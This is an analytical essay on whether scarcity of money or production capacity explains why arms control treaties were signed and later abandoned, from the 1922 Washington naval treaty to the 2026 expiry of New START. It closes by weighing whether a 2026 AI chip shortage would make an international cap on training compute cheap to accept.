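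Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, argues in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that even the promise of dialogue was not new. The three countries have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. On 25 November, the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said that the three foreign ministries would continue the work and might return to nuclear risks, according to the Russian news site Life.ru. As of early December, nobody had announced negotiations on new limits.

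### Missiles and warheads behind schedule

The United States is trying to replace its Minuteman III land-based missiles, first deployed in 1970, with a new missile called Sentinel. In 2024 the Defense Department estimated the programme's cost at $140.9 billion, about 81 percent above the 2020 estimate (Defense One, 2025). That increase triggered a review required by law, and the department withdrew its approval for full development. According to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*, new cost figures were still not ready in September 2026.

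GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026), a study by Congress's auditors, put the Sentinel missile's first flight test in March 2028, about four years late. The Air Force now plans to start flight tests in 2027, according to Stassis (2026), in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*. The Air Force also has to replace more than 600 silos, command bunkers and other facilities. It may have to buy land for 120 new silos, and it may need to keep the Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than planned.

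Warhead production is also a bottleneck. Each warhead needs a plutonium core, called a pit, and the United States has not made pits in large numbers since 1989. The government plans to make at least 80 a year, 30 at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico and 50 at a plant in South Carolina. The South Carolina plant will not be ready until September 2035 and will cost more than $22 billion, according to *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026). Buildings for processing uranium and lithium are each about six years late, and the cost of the lithium building has risen from at most $1.5 billion to $6 billion.

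The law required Los Alamos to make 10 pits in fiscal 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. The agency in charge told The Washington Times (2025) that whether the laboratory had met the requirement was secret. In April 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told Congress that the laboratory had "just begun" production. Yet a memo from February set a goal of 60 pits a year by the end of 2028. Congress has voted the money but the factories are still not ready, which is an ordinary material constraint.

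Russia's most visible failure is the Sarmat, the heavy missile that will replace the Soviet SS-18. A factory in what is now Ukraine built the SS-18, so Russia had to give the work to a design bureau that specialised in submarine missiles. Early plans put first deployment between 2018 and 2020. A test flight succeeded in April 2022, but another failed in February 2023. In September 2024 the missile exploded and destroyed its test silo, and another test failed in November 2025. A test on 12 May 2026 succeeded. *Russia moves troubled Sarmat nuclear missile toward deployment despite repeated test failures* (Murdoch, 2026) describes satellite images from November suggesting that Russia is preparing to deploy it anyway. If so, Russia would be relying on a missile with two known full successes in at least five attempts.

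The war in Ukraine is also a heavy financial burden for Russia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated Russia's military spending in 2024 at about $149 billion, or 7.1 percent of national output. Japan spent almost the same share in 1921, the year before it accepted the Washington limits. Kristensen and colleagues find that upgrades to Russia's land-based missiles and bombers are well behind schedule. They do not attribute the delays to the war, and the Sarmat missile was already late when the war began, so the effect of war spending on the nuclear programme is uncertain.

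### Why a production shortage did not save the limits

Neither country could have built large numbers of new missiles in 2026, so a one-year extension would have prevented almost no new construction. Both governments had also planned their modernisation programmes on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The simplest version of the scarcity argument therefore predicts an extension.

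The limits lapsed partly because both countries could exceed them by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles, without making new ones. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues) estimates that the United States has about 3,700 warheads, with about 1,770 deployed and 1,930 stored. Los Alamos would need more than 60 years to make 1,930 new plutonium pits at 30 a year.

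The United States could also put more warheads on its missiles. About 200 of the 400 deployed Minuteman missiles carry an older type of warhead and could take three instead of one, which would add about 400. To comply with the treaty, the Navy disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, and Lewis thinks it could reverse this fairly easily. The 56 tubes could hold missiles with up to eight warheads each, or 448 in all, if the Navy had enough missiles to fill them.

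Russia could also expand its deployed force by loading warheads it now keeps in storage. Kristensen and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that the increase could be as much as 60 percent. That may now be too high, since they count about 810 strategic warheads in Russian storage, or 45 percent of the 1,796 they consider deployed. Russia could make either increase much faster this way than by building new missiles. Loading the warheads would take hours or days for bombers, months for submarines and perhaps several years for land-based missiles.

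A country can add stored warheads only until its missiles are full. After that, growth depends on factories again, so the production shortage does limit a long race. But in the first few years exceeding a cap is easy, and a government that agrees not to do so gives up a valuable option. The delays may even have made that option more attractive, because with Sentinel years away, adding warheads to old missiles is the quickest way for the United States to respond to China.

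Russia's behavior fits the scarcity argument better. Russia was fighting an expensive war and testing an unreliable missile, and it offered to keep the caps. It would have given up little by doing so, since it was already at or slightly above the warhead limit, and the caps would have restrained a rival with more spare warheads. But Russia's offer was not enough when the richer United States believed that it needed a larger force to deter two rivals at once.

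### Sorting the endings by cause

The five endings had several causes each, and ranking them is a matter of judgement.

| | Resources recovered | Rival outside the treaty | New technology | Alleged cheating | Political breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 2002 | Contributed | Main cause | Contributed | No | No |
| START II, 2002 | No | No | Contributed | No | Main cause |
| CFE, 2007–23 | Contributed at first | Contributed | No | Contributed | Main cause |
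| INF, 2019 | No | Main cause | No | Main cause | Contributed |
| New START, 2023–26 | No | Main cause of the expiry | No | Contributed | Main cause of the suspension |

The outside rivals were North Korea and other "rogue" states for the ABM Treaty, China for the INF Treaty and New START, and to a lesser extent the Baltic states for CFE. Political breakdown covers disputes over matters other than the capped weapons, such as NATO enlargement and the war in Ukraine. It includes START II because Russia had tied that treaty to another one. The alleged cheating over CFE was Russia's failure to withdraw its troops from Georgia and Moldova, which breached a related promise rather than the weapons limits.

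Perkovich would give more weight to American domestic politics, which he thinks punish any leader who compromises with a rival. That helps explain why the US government preferred no limits to imperfect ones in 2026. It is a weaker explanation for the end of the ABM Treaty, since a Democratic president had also tried to loosen the treaty and nearly every senator had voted for missile defence.

The argument that states left these agreements because their resources had recovered is strongest for the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002. The United States then had the money and votes for missile defence that it had lacked in 1969, but it decided to leave only after a new threat emerged. Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty after years of economic growth, but withdrew when its army was short of tanks. The United States let New START expire when its missile and warhead programmes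 were years behind schedule.

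## When is a limit cheap to sign, and when is it cheap to keep?

A shortage of money or factories helps explain why governments signed several of these treaties, but it explains little about when most of them ended. One reason is that a government signs a cap once, judging by what it can build at the time, but has to keep it year after year while its factories, its rivals and its own politics change. Political scientists have separate theories of why states sign arms treaties, how long they make them last and why they comply. Few of these theories address scarcity directly, but most have implications for it.

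### Good compliance may mean an easy treaty

In the early 1990s a group of legal scholars and political scientists found that states mostly keep their treaties, with little threat of punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, replied that this record may only show how little the treaties required. They imagine a school district that cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. A school board member finds as few mistakes at its concerts as at a rival district's and concludes that rehearsals do not matter. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

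Downs and colleagues therefore try to judge a treaty's depth by estimating what states would have done without it, based on either the situation at signing or the trend beforehand. They admit that both baselines are crude. They show why depth matters with a simple game in which two countries agree to lower their tariffs from 100 percent and each would gain by cheating. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot deter it on a cut of more than about 37 percent. These numbers apply only to their example, but the same reasoning should hold for warships and missiles.

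The 1972 interim agreement on offensive missiles, which accompanied the ABM Treaty, was shallow by this measure. It froze land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. SALT II, which followed in 1979, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

The INF, CFE and START I treaties look much deeper. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count them, because the Soviet system that provides the baseline soon collapsed. This seems too cautious for the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union had destroyed its banned missiles by June 1991, while it still existed, and had built many of them only a few years earlier.

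The Washington treaty better fits the argument of Downs and colleagues, who describe it as the most ambitious arms agreement ever and the one with the most violations. The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga came to nearly 36,000 tons each, against a limit of 33,000. The Japanese cruiser Atago and the Italian cruiser Gorizia were about 20 percent heavier than announced. Their list also includes the battleship Yamato, but Japan began it in November 1937, after the treaty had ended. The actual violations were mostly in the size of individual ships, and none of these navies secretly built an extra battleship. The treaty therefore held where it restricted the navies most, which weakens the case that deep limits need strong enforcement.

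Scarcity can also produce good compliance. Russia kept to New START's launcher limit, for example, but it never had enough deployed launchers to exceed it.

### Do treaties only record decisions already made?

The strategist Colin Gray attacked arms control more broadly, arguing in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms limits have merely reflected the state of international relations. Bauer's *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms* summarises Gray's paradox as the claim that arms control is impossible when countries need it and unnecessary when they can get it. Costlow applies a similar argument to 1922. Keith Payne, who co-founded the think tank where Costlow works, repeats Gray's quip in a foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026): "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?"

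The 2002 Moscow Treaty fits Gray's paradox closely, since President Bush had already announced the cuts. The failure of the World Disarmament Conference fits too, because France and Germany distrusted each other too much to agree. The 1927 Geneva conference does not fit, because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers even though they were on reasonably good terms and had fought on the same side nine years earlier. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021) gives the INF Treaty as an example of an agreement that governments negotiated while relations were tense. Gray's supporters could answer that Gorbachev had already eased the hostility by 1987. That may be so, but the paradox becomes impossible to test if every agreement counts as proof that relations had improved.

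Dodge also argues that the United States avoids weapons programmes that would violate even the "spirit" of a treaty, while its adversaries ignore treaties that become inconvenient. If she is right, treaties do change the behaviour of at least one party, and her objection is that they restrain the wrong country. That objection is serious, but it is different from saying that treaties have no effect.

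A treaty can also matter when it confirms what both governments already want. Suppose two countries would each be content with 100 missiles, but each builds 115 because it fears that the other will build 130. A cap of 100 that both can check would let each build 15 fewer, though a historian might conclude that it had changed nothing because it matched what they wanted all along. Britain was in a similar position after the First World War, when it cancelled three battlecruisers while the Americans kept building. It wanted fewer ships but needed a treaty to make that choice safe.

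How much a cap saves is uncertain because it depends on what the government would otherwise have built. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020) estimated what the Defense Department might pay if New START expired. According to Breaking Defense, the one-time cost would be zero if the United States kept to its plans, $100 million to $172 billion if it returned to START II levels, and $88 billion to $439 billion if it returned to START I levels. Expanding to the Moscow Treaty's 1,700 to 2,200 warheads would add nothing to the department's costs, according to Inside Defense's *Dems call on Trump to extend New START Treaty*, presumably because the military could load stored warheads onto existing missiles.

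The Arms Control Association's *CBO Report Strengthens Case for New START Extension* stresses the highest figure, $439 billion, and a further $28 billion a year. That is a fair warning about the cost of a full arms race, but the United States was not planning to return to START I levels, so the treaty's saving in 2020 was probably much nearer the bottom of the range.

### Holding out for a better share

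*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) argues that when two governments expect to deal with each other for decades, an agreement can be easier to keep but harder to reach. Each can deter cheating by threatening to retaliate later, but each also has more reason to hold out for a slightly better share of the benefits, because that share will last for decades.

Fearon models this as a war of attrition, in which both sides lose out from having no agreement until one gives way. In one example, the better share is worth 20 percent more than the worse one, and both sides value each year's benefits 10 percent less than the previous year's. Even in the slowest version of the model, they agree within a year about 63 percent of the time. The rest of the time, both are still paying for an arms race that neither wants.

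The side that loses less from having no agreement can wait longer and tends to get the terms it prefers. A shortage on one side can therefore make that side more eager to sign and the other side less willing. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He concluded that this gave the United States its greatest bargaining power, which it should not give up for little in return. In 2020 the Trump administration's chief arms control official claimed that the United States could spend Russia and China "into oblivion", according to the Arms Control Association.

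Dulles's memo also bears on the argument about enforcement. Fearon points out that if fear of cheating were the main reason treaties were shallow, we would expect leaders to have looked hard for better ways to detect it. American officials in the 1950s did worry about verification, but Dulles preferred to continue a race he expected to win.

This helps explain why Japan accepted 60 percent in 1922 even though it could have afforded another battleship or two. Hughes could tolerate a failed conference better than Katō could. The 1930 treaty also fits, because it was due to expire before its low final ratio for heavy cruisers applied, which made the ratio easier for Japan to accept.

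Other cases fit Fearon's argument less well. The ABM, INF and CFE treaties had no end date, and more than twenty countries negotiated the CFE treaty in under two years. Fearon's argument is about how long governments expect an agreement to last, which may be shorter than its text suggests if any party can withdraw on a few months' notice. But the offer to keep New START's limits in 2026 failed even though it was for only one year, and on Fearon's account such a short agreement should have been among the easiest to reach.

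Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, offers an explanation that is compatible with Fearon's theory. Leaders bargain seriously only if they think having no agreement would hurt them, and no recent event had frightened the great powers as the Cuban missile crisis did in 1962. They may also delay because they hope to trade arms limits for political concessions, for example over Ukraine. If the American government saw little harm in letting the limits lapse, shortening the extension would not have helped much.

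### Fixed terms and renegotiation

Political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that governments often give agreements an end date because they cannot predict how the benefits will be divided later. The main example in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which raised prices by giving each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares permanently, while African producers, whose output was growing quickly, wanted room to expand. A fixed term made agreement possible because each country could accept its quota for a few years and then bargain again. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

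In a random sample of 234 agreements, Koremenos found that most had a fixed term. Her book on the same sample, *The Continent of International Law*, reports that more than 80 percent of economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of environmental ones. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she finds that fixed terms become more common as uncertainty rises and as governments become more averse to risk. Fixed terms are less useful when outside events make it hard to tell what the agreement has done, a problem she models in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001).

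A cap signed during a shortage creates this kind of uncertainty, because nobody knows when each party's capacity will recover. A fixed term should therefore make the cap easier to sign. Japan accepted the 1930 naval treaty on the understanding that it could reopen the ratios in 1935, which seems to support this.

But a fixed term guarantees only another negotiation. The coffee exporters all wanted high prices, so they had a reason to agree on new quotas. Japan wanted to abolish the naval ratios altogether, and the 1935 conference could not save them. New START's limits would likewise lapse after its single five-year extension unless both governments made a new decision to keep them. Koremenos compares the end of a successful agreement to the end of treatment for a broken leg that has healed, but the naval rivalry in 1936 and the nuclear rivalry in 2026 were both unresolved.

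Koremenos also warns that a permanent treaty is not necessarily a deep one. Governments may accept a permanent commitment because it is vague and requires very little of them. A short-term treaty with demanding limits can change their behaviour much more.

### What a rival can see

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring is the main obstacle. A treaty works only if each side can see enough to catch the other cheating, but inspections that reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that would help an enemy in a war. The two sides will not agree if no level of inspection is both informative enough for one and safe enough for the other. Governments can avoid the problem when spies, newspapers or satellites already show them what they need to know.

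Coe and Vaynman's best evidence from the interwar years is the difference between battleships and other weapons. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty thought inspections unnecessary because there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships or the size of their guns. It conceded that spies might miss a small excess in tonnage but thought this mattered little. Most violations of the Washington treaty were of this kind.

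Aircraft and armies were harder to watch. A factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers, and a country with conscription could call up trained men quickly. France wanted inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weak. Inspections were technically possible, since the Allies had inspected Germany after 1919 and both the French and the British thought the system had worked.

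Britain objected to inspections, partly because they would have revealed how little it had. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty wrote of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the 1925 Locarno treaty to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how poorly prepared Britain was to keep that promise. The shortage of money gave Britain a reason to want limits, but it also made agreement harder by giving Britain a reason to refuse the inspections that would have made those limits credible.

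Some negotiations failed for reasons other than the difficulty of monitoring. The three navies could count one another's cruisers as easily in 1927 as in 1930, but only the 1930 conference succeeded. The dispute at Geneva in 1932–34 over whether Germany should have equal rights would have been very difficult to settle even with perfect inspections.

Coe and Vaynman's theory fits the Cold War better. An American proposal in 1964 to freeze missile numbers failed, but the 1972 agreements succeeded after satellites made it possible to count missile silos. The INF Treaty covered mobile missiles, which could be hidden from satellites. The Americans first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories, and the two sides settled on narrower inspections. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor could identify banned missiles without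 revealing the design of the permitted ones.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a treaty needs more monitoring the faster a state could build the banned weapons. Cheating would take a long time during a shortage, so light monitoring is enough. When the shortage ends, the same monitoring may no longer be enough. A cap can therefore become harder to trust at the same time as states give up more by keeping it.

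### Political upheaval

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only slightly more common than wars between states. She argues that political upheaval can lead to agreements in two ways. A state may gamble on a strictly inspected treaty with another state that is likely to cheat, as with the INF Treaty. Or states that had cooperated informally may put their restraint in writing, with light monitoring, in case the other side changes.

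The 1930 naval treaty followed changes of leader in all three countries, which is at least consistent with Vaynman's theory, although those governments were hardly enemies who expected constant cheating. Hitler's rise to power in 1933 was a much greater upheaval, and it ended the chances of an agreement. This fits the theory, which concerns changes that leave rivals unsure, because Hitler's first year in power gave them fairly clear evidence of his intentions. But it is difficult to tell the two kinds of change apart without hindsight.

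### What a cap costs each year

A simple model can show how a state's loss from a cap changes after signing. Each year, the state loses the value of what it would have built above the cap, minus what it would have paid to build it. This loss is zero while the state has headroom. Once the capacity it would have had without the cap exceeds the cap, the yearly loss is *v* × (capacity − cap), where *v* is the value of each extra unit to the state after paying for it.

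Suppose country A can build and maintain a force of 100 units, the cap is 110, and A's capacity grows by 3 percent a year. After *t* years its capacity is 100 × 1.03^*t*, which reaches 110 when *t* = ln(1.1) / ln(1.03), or after about 3.2 years. From then on the cap binds, and A gives up more every year. Country B starts with a capacity of 80, but its capacity grows by 8 percent a year. The table uses *v* = 1 for both countries.

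| Years after signing | A's capacity | Yearly cost to A | B's capacity | Yearly cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0 | 80.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 109.3 | 0 | 100.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 112.6 | 2.6 | 108.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 115.9 | 5.9 | 117.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 134.4 | 24.4 | 172.7 | 62.7 |

The cap binds A first and doesn't bind B until about 4.1 years in, so until then B benefits from the limit on A without giving anything up. Suppose that each side dislikes a rival's extra unit as much as it values one of its own. The treaty starts to favor A after about 4.7 years, when B would have overtaken A without it. By the tenth year A gives up 24.4 units and B gives up 62.7, so A gains from the treaty and B, the poorer country when it signed, has a reason to leave.

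China is the clearest current example of a country like B. Its nuclear stockpile roughly tripled between 2020 and 2024, so a cap near its present size would soon restrict it heavily. A cap at the American level would restrict it little for years, but the United States would be agreeing to let China catch up.

A's costs also rise steeply with the length of the treaty. Summed at the end of each year, they come to 8.5 units over five years and 92.4 over ten, almost eleven times as much. This is a strong reason to give a cap a fixed term when capacity is likely to grow. Another option is to raise the cap by 3 percent a year. A would then never reach it, but the treaty would not restrain A either.

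The model fits some of the cases badly. In 1934 Japan's economy was far smaller than America's and was not about to overtake it. As American building increased, Japan should have valued the caps more, because they would soon have restrained a much richer rival. It gave notice anyway, for reasons of status and domestic politics that the model leaves out. The model also assumes steady growth, but capacity can jump when a legislature votes more money or a military loads stored warheads. In 2026 American missile factories were behind schedule, yet the United States could have exceeded New START's warhead limit almost at once.

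### The cases side by side

The table lists what was scarce, whether the cap constrained the parties at signing, and when the shortage eased. Some entries simplify disagreements among historians. For example, the Stimson Center, an American think tank, says Nixon accepted the ABM Treaty's cap, which he did not much like, because of domestic politics, high costs and the limits of the technology.

The time between recovery and exit varies widely. Japan gave notice about two years after its government began to borrow freely. The United States left the ABM Treaty nearly four years after its budget returned to surplus. Russia suspended the CFE Treaty after eight years of growth. The INF Treaty lasted twenty years after Russia's recovery began. We would expect some variation under the model, since headroom and growth differ from case to case, but we would not expect the INF Treaty, which left no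 headroom, to last so long.

| Case | What was scarce | Did the cap bind at signing? | When the shortage eased | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Money in Britain and Japan; votes in Congress | Yes, on ships under construction | 1932 in Japan; 1933 in the United States | Japan gave notice in December 1934; ended in December 1936 |
| Geneva, 1927 | Money, mainly in Britain and Japan | No agreement | Does not apply | Talks failed in August 1927 |
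| London, 1930 | Money in all three countries | Yes for Japan's heavy cruisers; not yet for the American ones | 1932 in Japan; 1933 in the United States | Expired in December 1936 |
| World Disarmament Conference, 1932–34 | Money almost everywhere | No agreement | Gradually from 1933 | Germany left in October 1933; talks faded out in 1934 |
| Anglo-German agreement, 1935 | Shipyards, steel and skilled labour in Germany | No | Not before the war | Germany denounced it in April 1939 |
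| Second London, 1936 | Less money than the navies wanted | Yes, on the size of ships; no cap on totals | Late 1930s, with rearmament | Parties suspended it in 1939 |
| ABM, 1972 | Votes in Congress; workable technology | Barely on numbers; yes on testing | Late 1990s in the United States | The United States withdrew in June 2002 |
| INF, 1987 | Economic growth in the Soviet Union | Yes, on both sides | From 1999 in Russia | The United States withdrew in August 2019 |
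| CFE, 1990 | Money in the Soviet Union | Yes, on both sides; Russia's total soon had headroom | From 1999 in Russia | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023 |
| START I, 1991 | Money in the Soviet Union | Yes, on both sides | From 1999 in Russia | Expired in December 2009 |
| START II, 1993 | Money and new missiles in Russia | Yes for the United States; for Russia, mainly the ban on multiple warheads | Only partly by 2002 | Russia abandoned it in June 2002; never in force |
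| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | New missiles in Russia | Hardly; the United States had already announced its cuts | Only partly by 2011 | New START replaced it in February 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | New missiles in Russia | Yes for the United States; hardly for Russia | Not by 2026 | Russia suspended participation in 2023; expired in February 2026 |
| One-year extension, 2026 | Money in Russia; missile production in both countries; warhead production in the United States | No agreement; it would have kept stored warheads off missiles | Not yet | The United States declined Russia's offer |

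## Would a shortage of AI chips make a cap on training compute cheap to accept?

In late 2026 nobody can buy as many AI chips as they want, and the shortage may last another two years. Governments could use that time to agree on a cap slightly above the largest training run their companies can manage. They would not have to cancel anything to sign, and each would gain some assurance that its rivals will not race ahead once supply recovers. If they waited until then, they would have to give up far more to make the same promise. History gives this argument some support. Katō Tomosaburō accepted limits in 1922 partly because he thought Japan could not pay for the fleet he had planned, and Laird and Packard came to favour a strict cap on missile defences once they doubted that Congress would fund more sites. A few factories also make almost all of the most advanced AI chips, so governments could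 count new chips fairly easily.

### Proposals that would bind at once

Most researchers who have drafted treaties on training compute propose something different. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects AI much smarter than humans to be extremely dangerous, and they want to postpone such systems, possibly for decades.

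Leading models already exceeded this cap of 10^24 FLOP when the proposal appeared in November 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and neither was the largest model of its time. If each chip sustains 10^15 operations per second, 10,000 chips would reach the cap in about 28 hours. A run on 100,000 chips for 100 days would use more than 860 times as much compute as the cap allows.

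The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored sites. At the same speed, 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the two limits are consistent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many universities and small companies could afford.

Like the INF Treaty, which banned missiles that both sides already had, this cap would do more than formalize an existing shortage. Scher and colleagues accept that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up the American lead in AI, and they say the political will for it does not yet exist. They justify the cap by the risk of human extinction, which many experts put at around 10 percent. A chip shortage makes little difference to that argument.

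Earlier proposals also set low thresholds. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review several that would begin closer oversight at between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, one of which adds an outright ban at 2.5 × 10^25. By comparison, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order only required companies to report runs above 10^26. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose quotas on chip production and limits built into the chips themselves. Such a quota is the closest counterpart to the tonnage caps of the naval treaties because it would limit additions to the stock of chips, but it would not affect the chips that companies already own.

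### Finke's exit clause

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a similar cap, in a treaty between NATO's members and China that would last five years while a new organisation drew up conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of that period, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Any party could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

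Finke bases the notice period on the danger that a country outside the treaty might buy enough chips for a run at the cap and start building a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when construction began could be free to respond by the time the centre opened. The reasoning is sound for that case, but the notice period protects the parties from an outsider better than from one another. A party that already owned enough chips could prepare a larger run during the four months and start it on the day its notice expired.

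Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could build frontier AI. One of his reasons is the "relative success" of the Washington treaty. But that treaty had a withdrawal clause, Article XXIII, which let a country leave on two years' notice without explanation, and Japan used it. Finke's appendix describes the clause, though it wrongly says that Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period, when Japan did so less than 13 years after signing.

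A narrower version of his claim holds up better. No peacetime notice could end the Washington treaty before the end of 1936, and the capital ship limits lasted until then. This supports a guaranteed first period in which no party may leave, followed by a long notice requirement. Under the treaty Finke recommends, a party could give notice in the first year and be free four months later. Governments that expect their view of AI to change quickly would be less willing to accept a guaranteed period, and Finke gives weight to that objection.

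### Plenty of money and too few chips

The shortage in 2026 is mainly one of memory. AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack close to the processor so that data can move quickly. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that AI demand for this memory is causing shortages in other industries too. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports a forecast by the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, that the worst will last until mid-2027 and that supply will probably not match demand before late 2028. He benefits when customers expect higher prices, but buyers are acting as if they believe him. Server makers have raised prices by up to 45 percent months after signing contracts, and financial firms are still paying, according to *AI server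 makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026).

Supply is still growing fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimated in its *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter. Their combined computing power equaled that of 2 million H100s, twice the second quarter's total. There is a shortage because customers want even more than this.

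Electricity and buildings also limit expansion, since a large AI site can use as much power as a small city. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data centre power capacity in both 2024 and 2025. Power constraints had not stopped the expansion by then, although they may have slowed it in some places.

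In 1921 British shipyards had too little work and governments wanted to save money. Chip factories in 2026 are full, and their customers have money to spend. A company waiting for chips does not want fewer of them, so this shortage does not create a group that would press for a cap as Treasury officials pressed for naval limits.

The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 is a closer parallel. Germany was building as fast as it could and accepted a cap well above what it could reach, so it gave up almost nothing by agreeing, and the cap did almost nothing to limit its building.

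Conditions might be closer to those of 1921 after the shortage ends. Howell warns that the rush to expand could end in overcapacity. Chip factories might then stand idle and investors might want to spend less, which would give companies and governments a stronger motive to agree on limits than they have now.

### Who imposed the shortage?

The three navies were short of money at the same time, and none had caused the others' difficulties, though Britain's war debt to the United States was a partial exception. The memory shortage similarly raises costs for every buyer.

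China is short of advanced AI chips partly because the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. The US government has revised the rules several times.

If a cap fixed each country's share of computing power at its present level, China would be promising to respect a disadvantage that the United States had created by restricting its chip supply. Germany was in this position after 1919, and its governments spent the next decade demanding equal rights. A single cap for both countries would be more attractive to Beijing but harder for Washington to accept, since it would restrain the Americans first.

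The United States could offer to relax its export rules if China accepted a cap, much as Hughes conceded a freeze on Pacific bases to win Japan's agreement. But relaxing the rules would end China's shortage, so a cap that China could not have reached for years might begin to bind within months of the first deliveries. The American government can also change the rules by decree, so neither side can predict how long China would stay below the cap.

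### Talks without numbers

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI but have not announced any negotiation on compute. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed to open a line of communication in September 2026, when Trump hosted Xi in Washington. The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one still calls it AI. Otherwise the statements match, promising a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another meeting by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions chips or limits on training.

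Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. This fits earlier talks, in which the side with the lead saw less need for limits. Both statements were general, though, so they don't show that China would accept a cap.

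Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement covers how countries use AI, so a country could follow it with any number of chips.

### How long would the headroom last?

In the cost model from the last section, a cap set 10 percent above a country's capacity binds after ln(1.1) / ln(*g*) years if that capacity multiplies by *g* each year. A force that grew by 3 percent a year would reach the cap in 3.2 years. The table uses three measured values of *g* for AI compute: 2.5 for quarterly chip sales, 3 for the world's total stock in 2025, and 4 for OpenAI's computing power in recent years.

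| Cap at signing | Binds if capacity grows 2.5× a year | 3× a year | 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent above reach | 1.2 months | 1.0 months | 0.8 months |
| Twice what the country can reach | 9 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| Ten times what it can reach | 30 months | 25 months | 20 months |

Epoch AI measured the lowest of these growth rates during the memory shortage, so the shortage is not holding growth below them. To stay above capacity for the two years until late 2028, a cap would have to start at about six times present capacity. To stay above it for all of Finke's five-year term, the cap would have to start at about 98 times present capacity, which would do little to reassure rivals.

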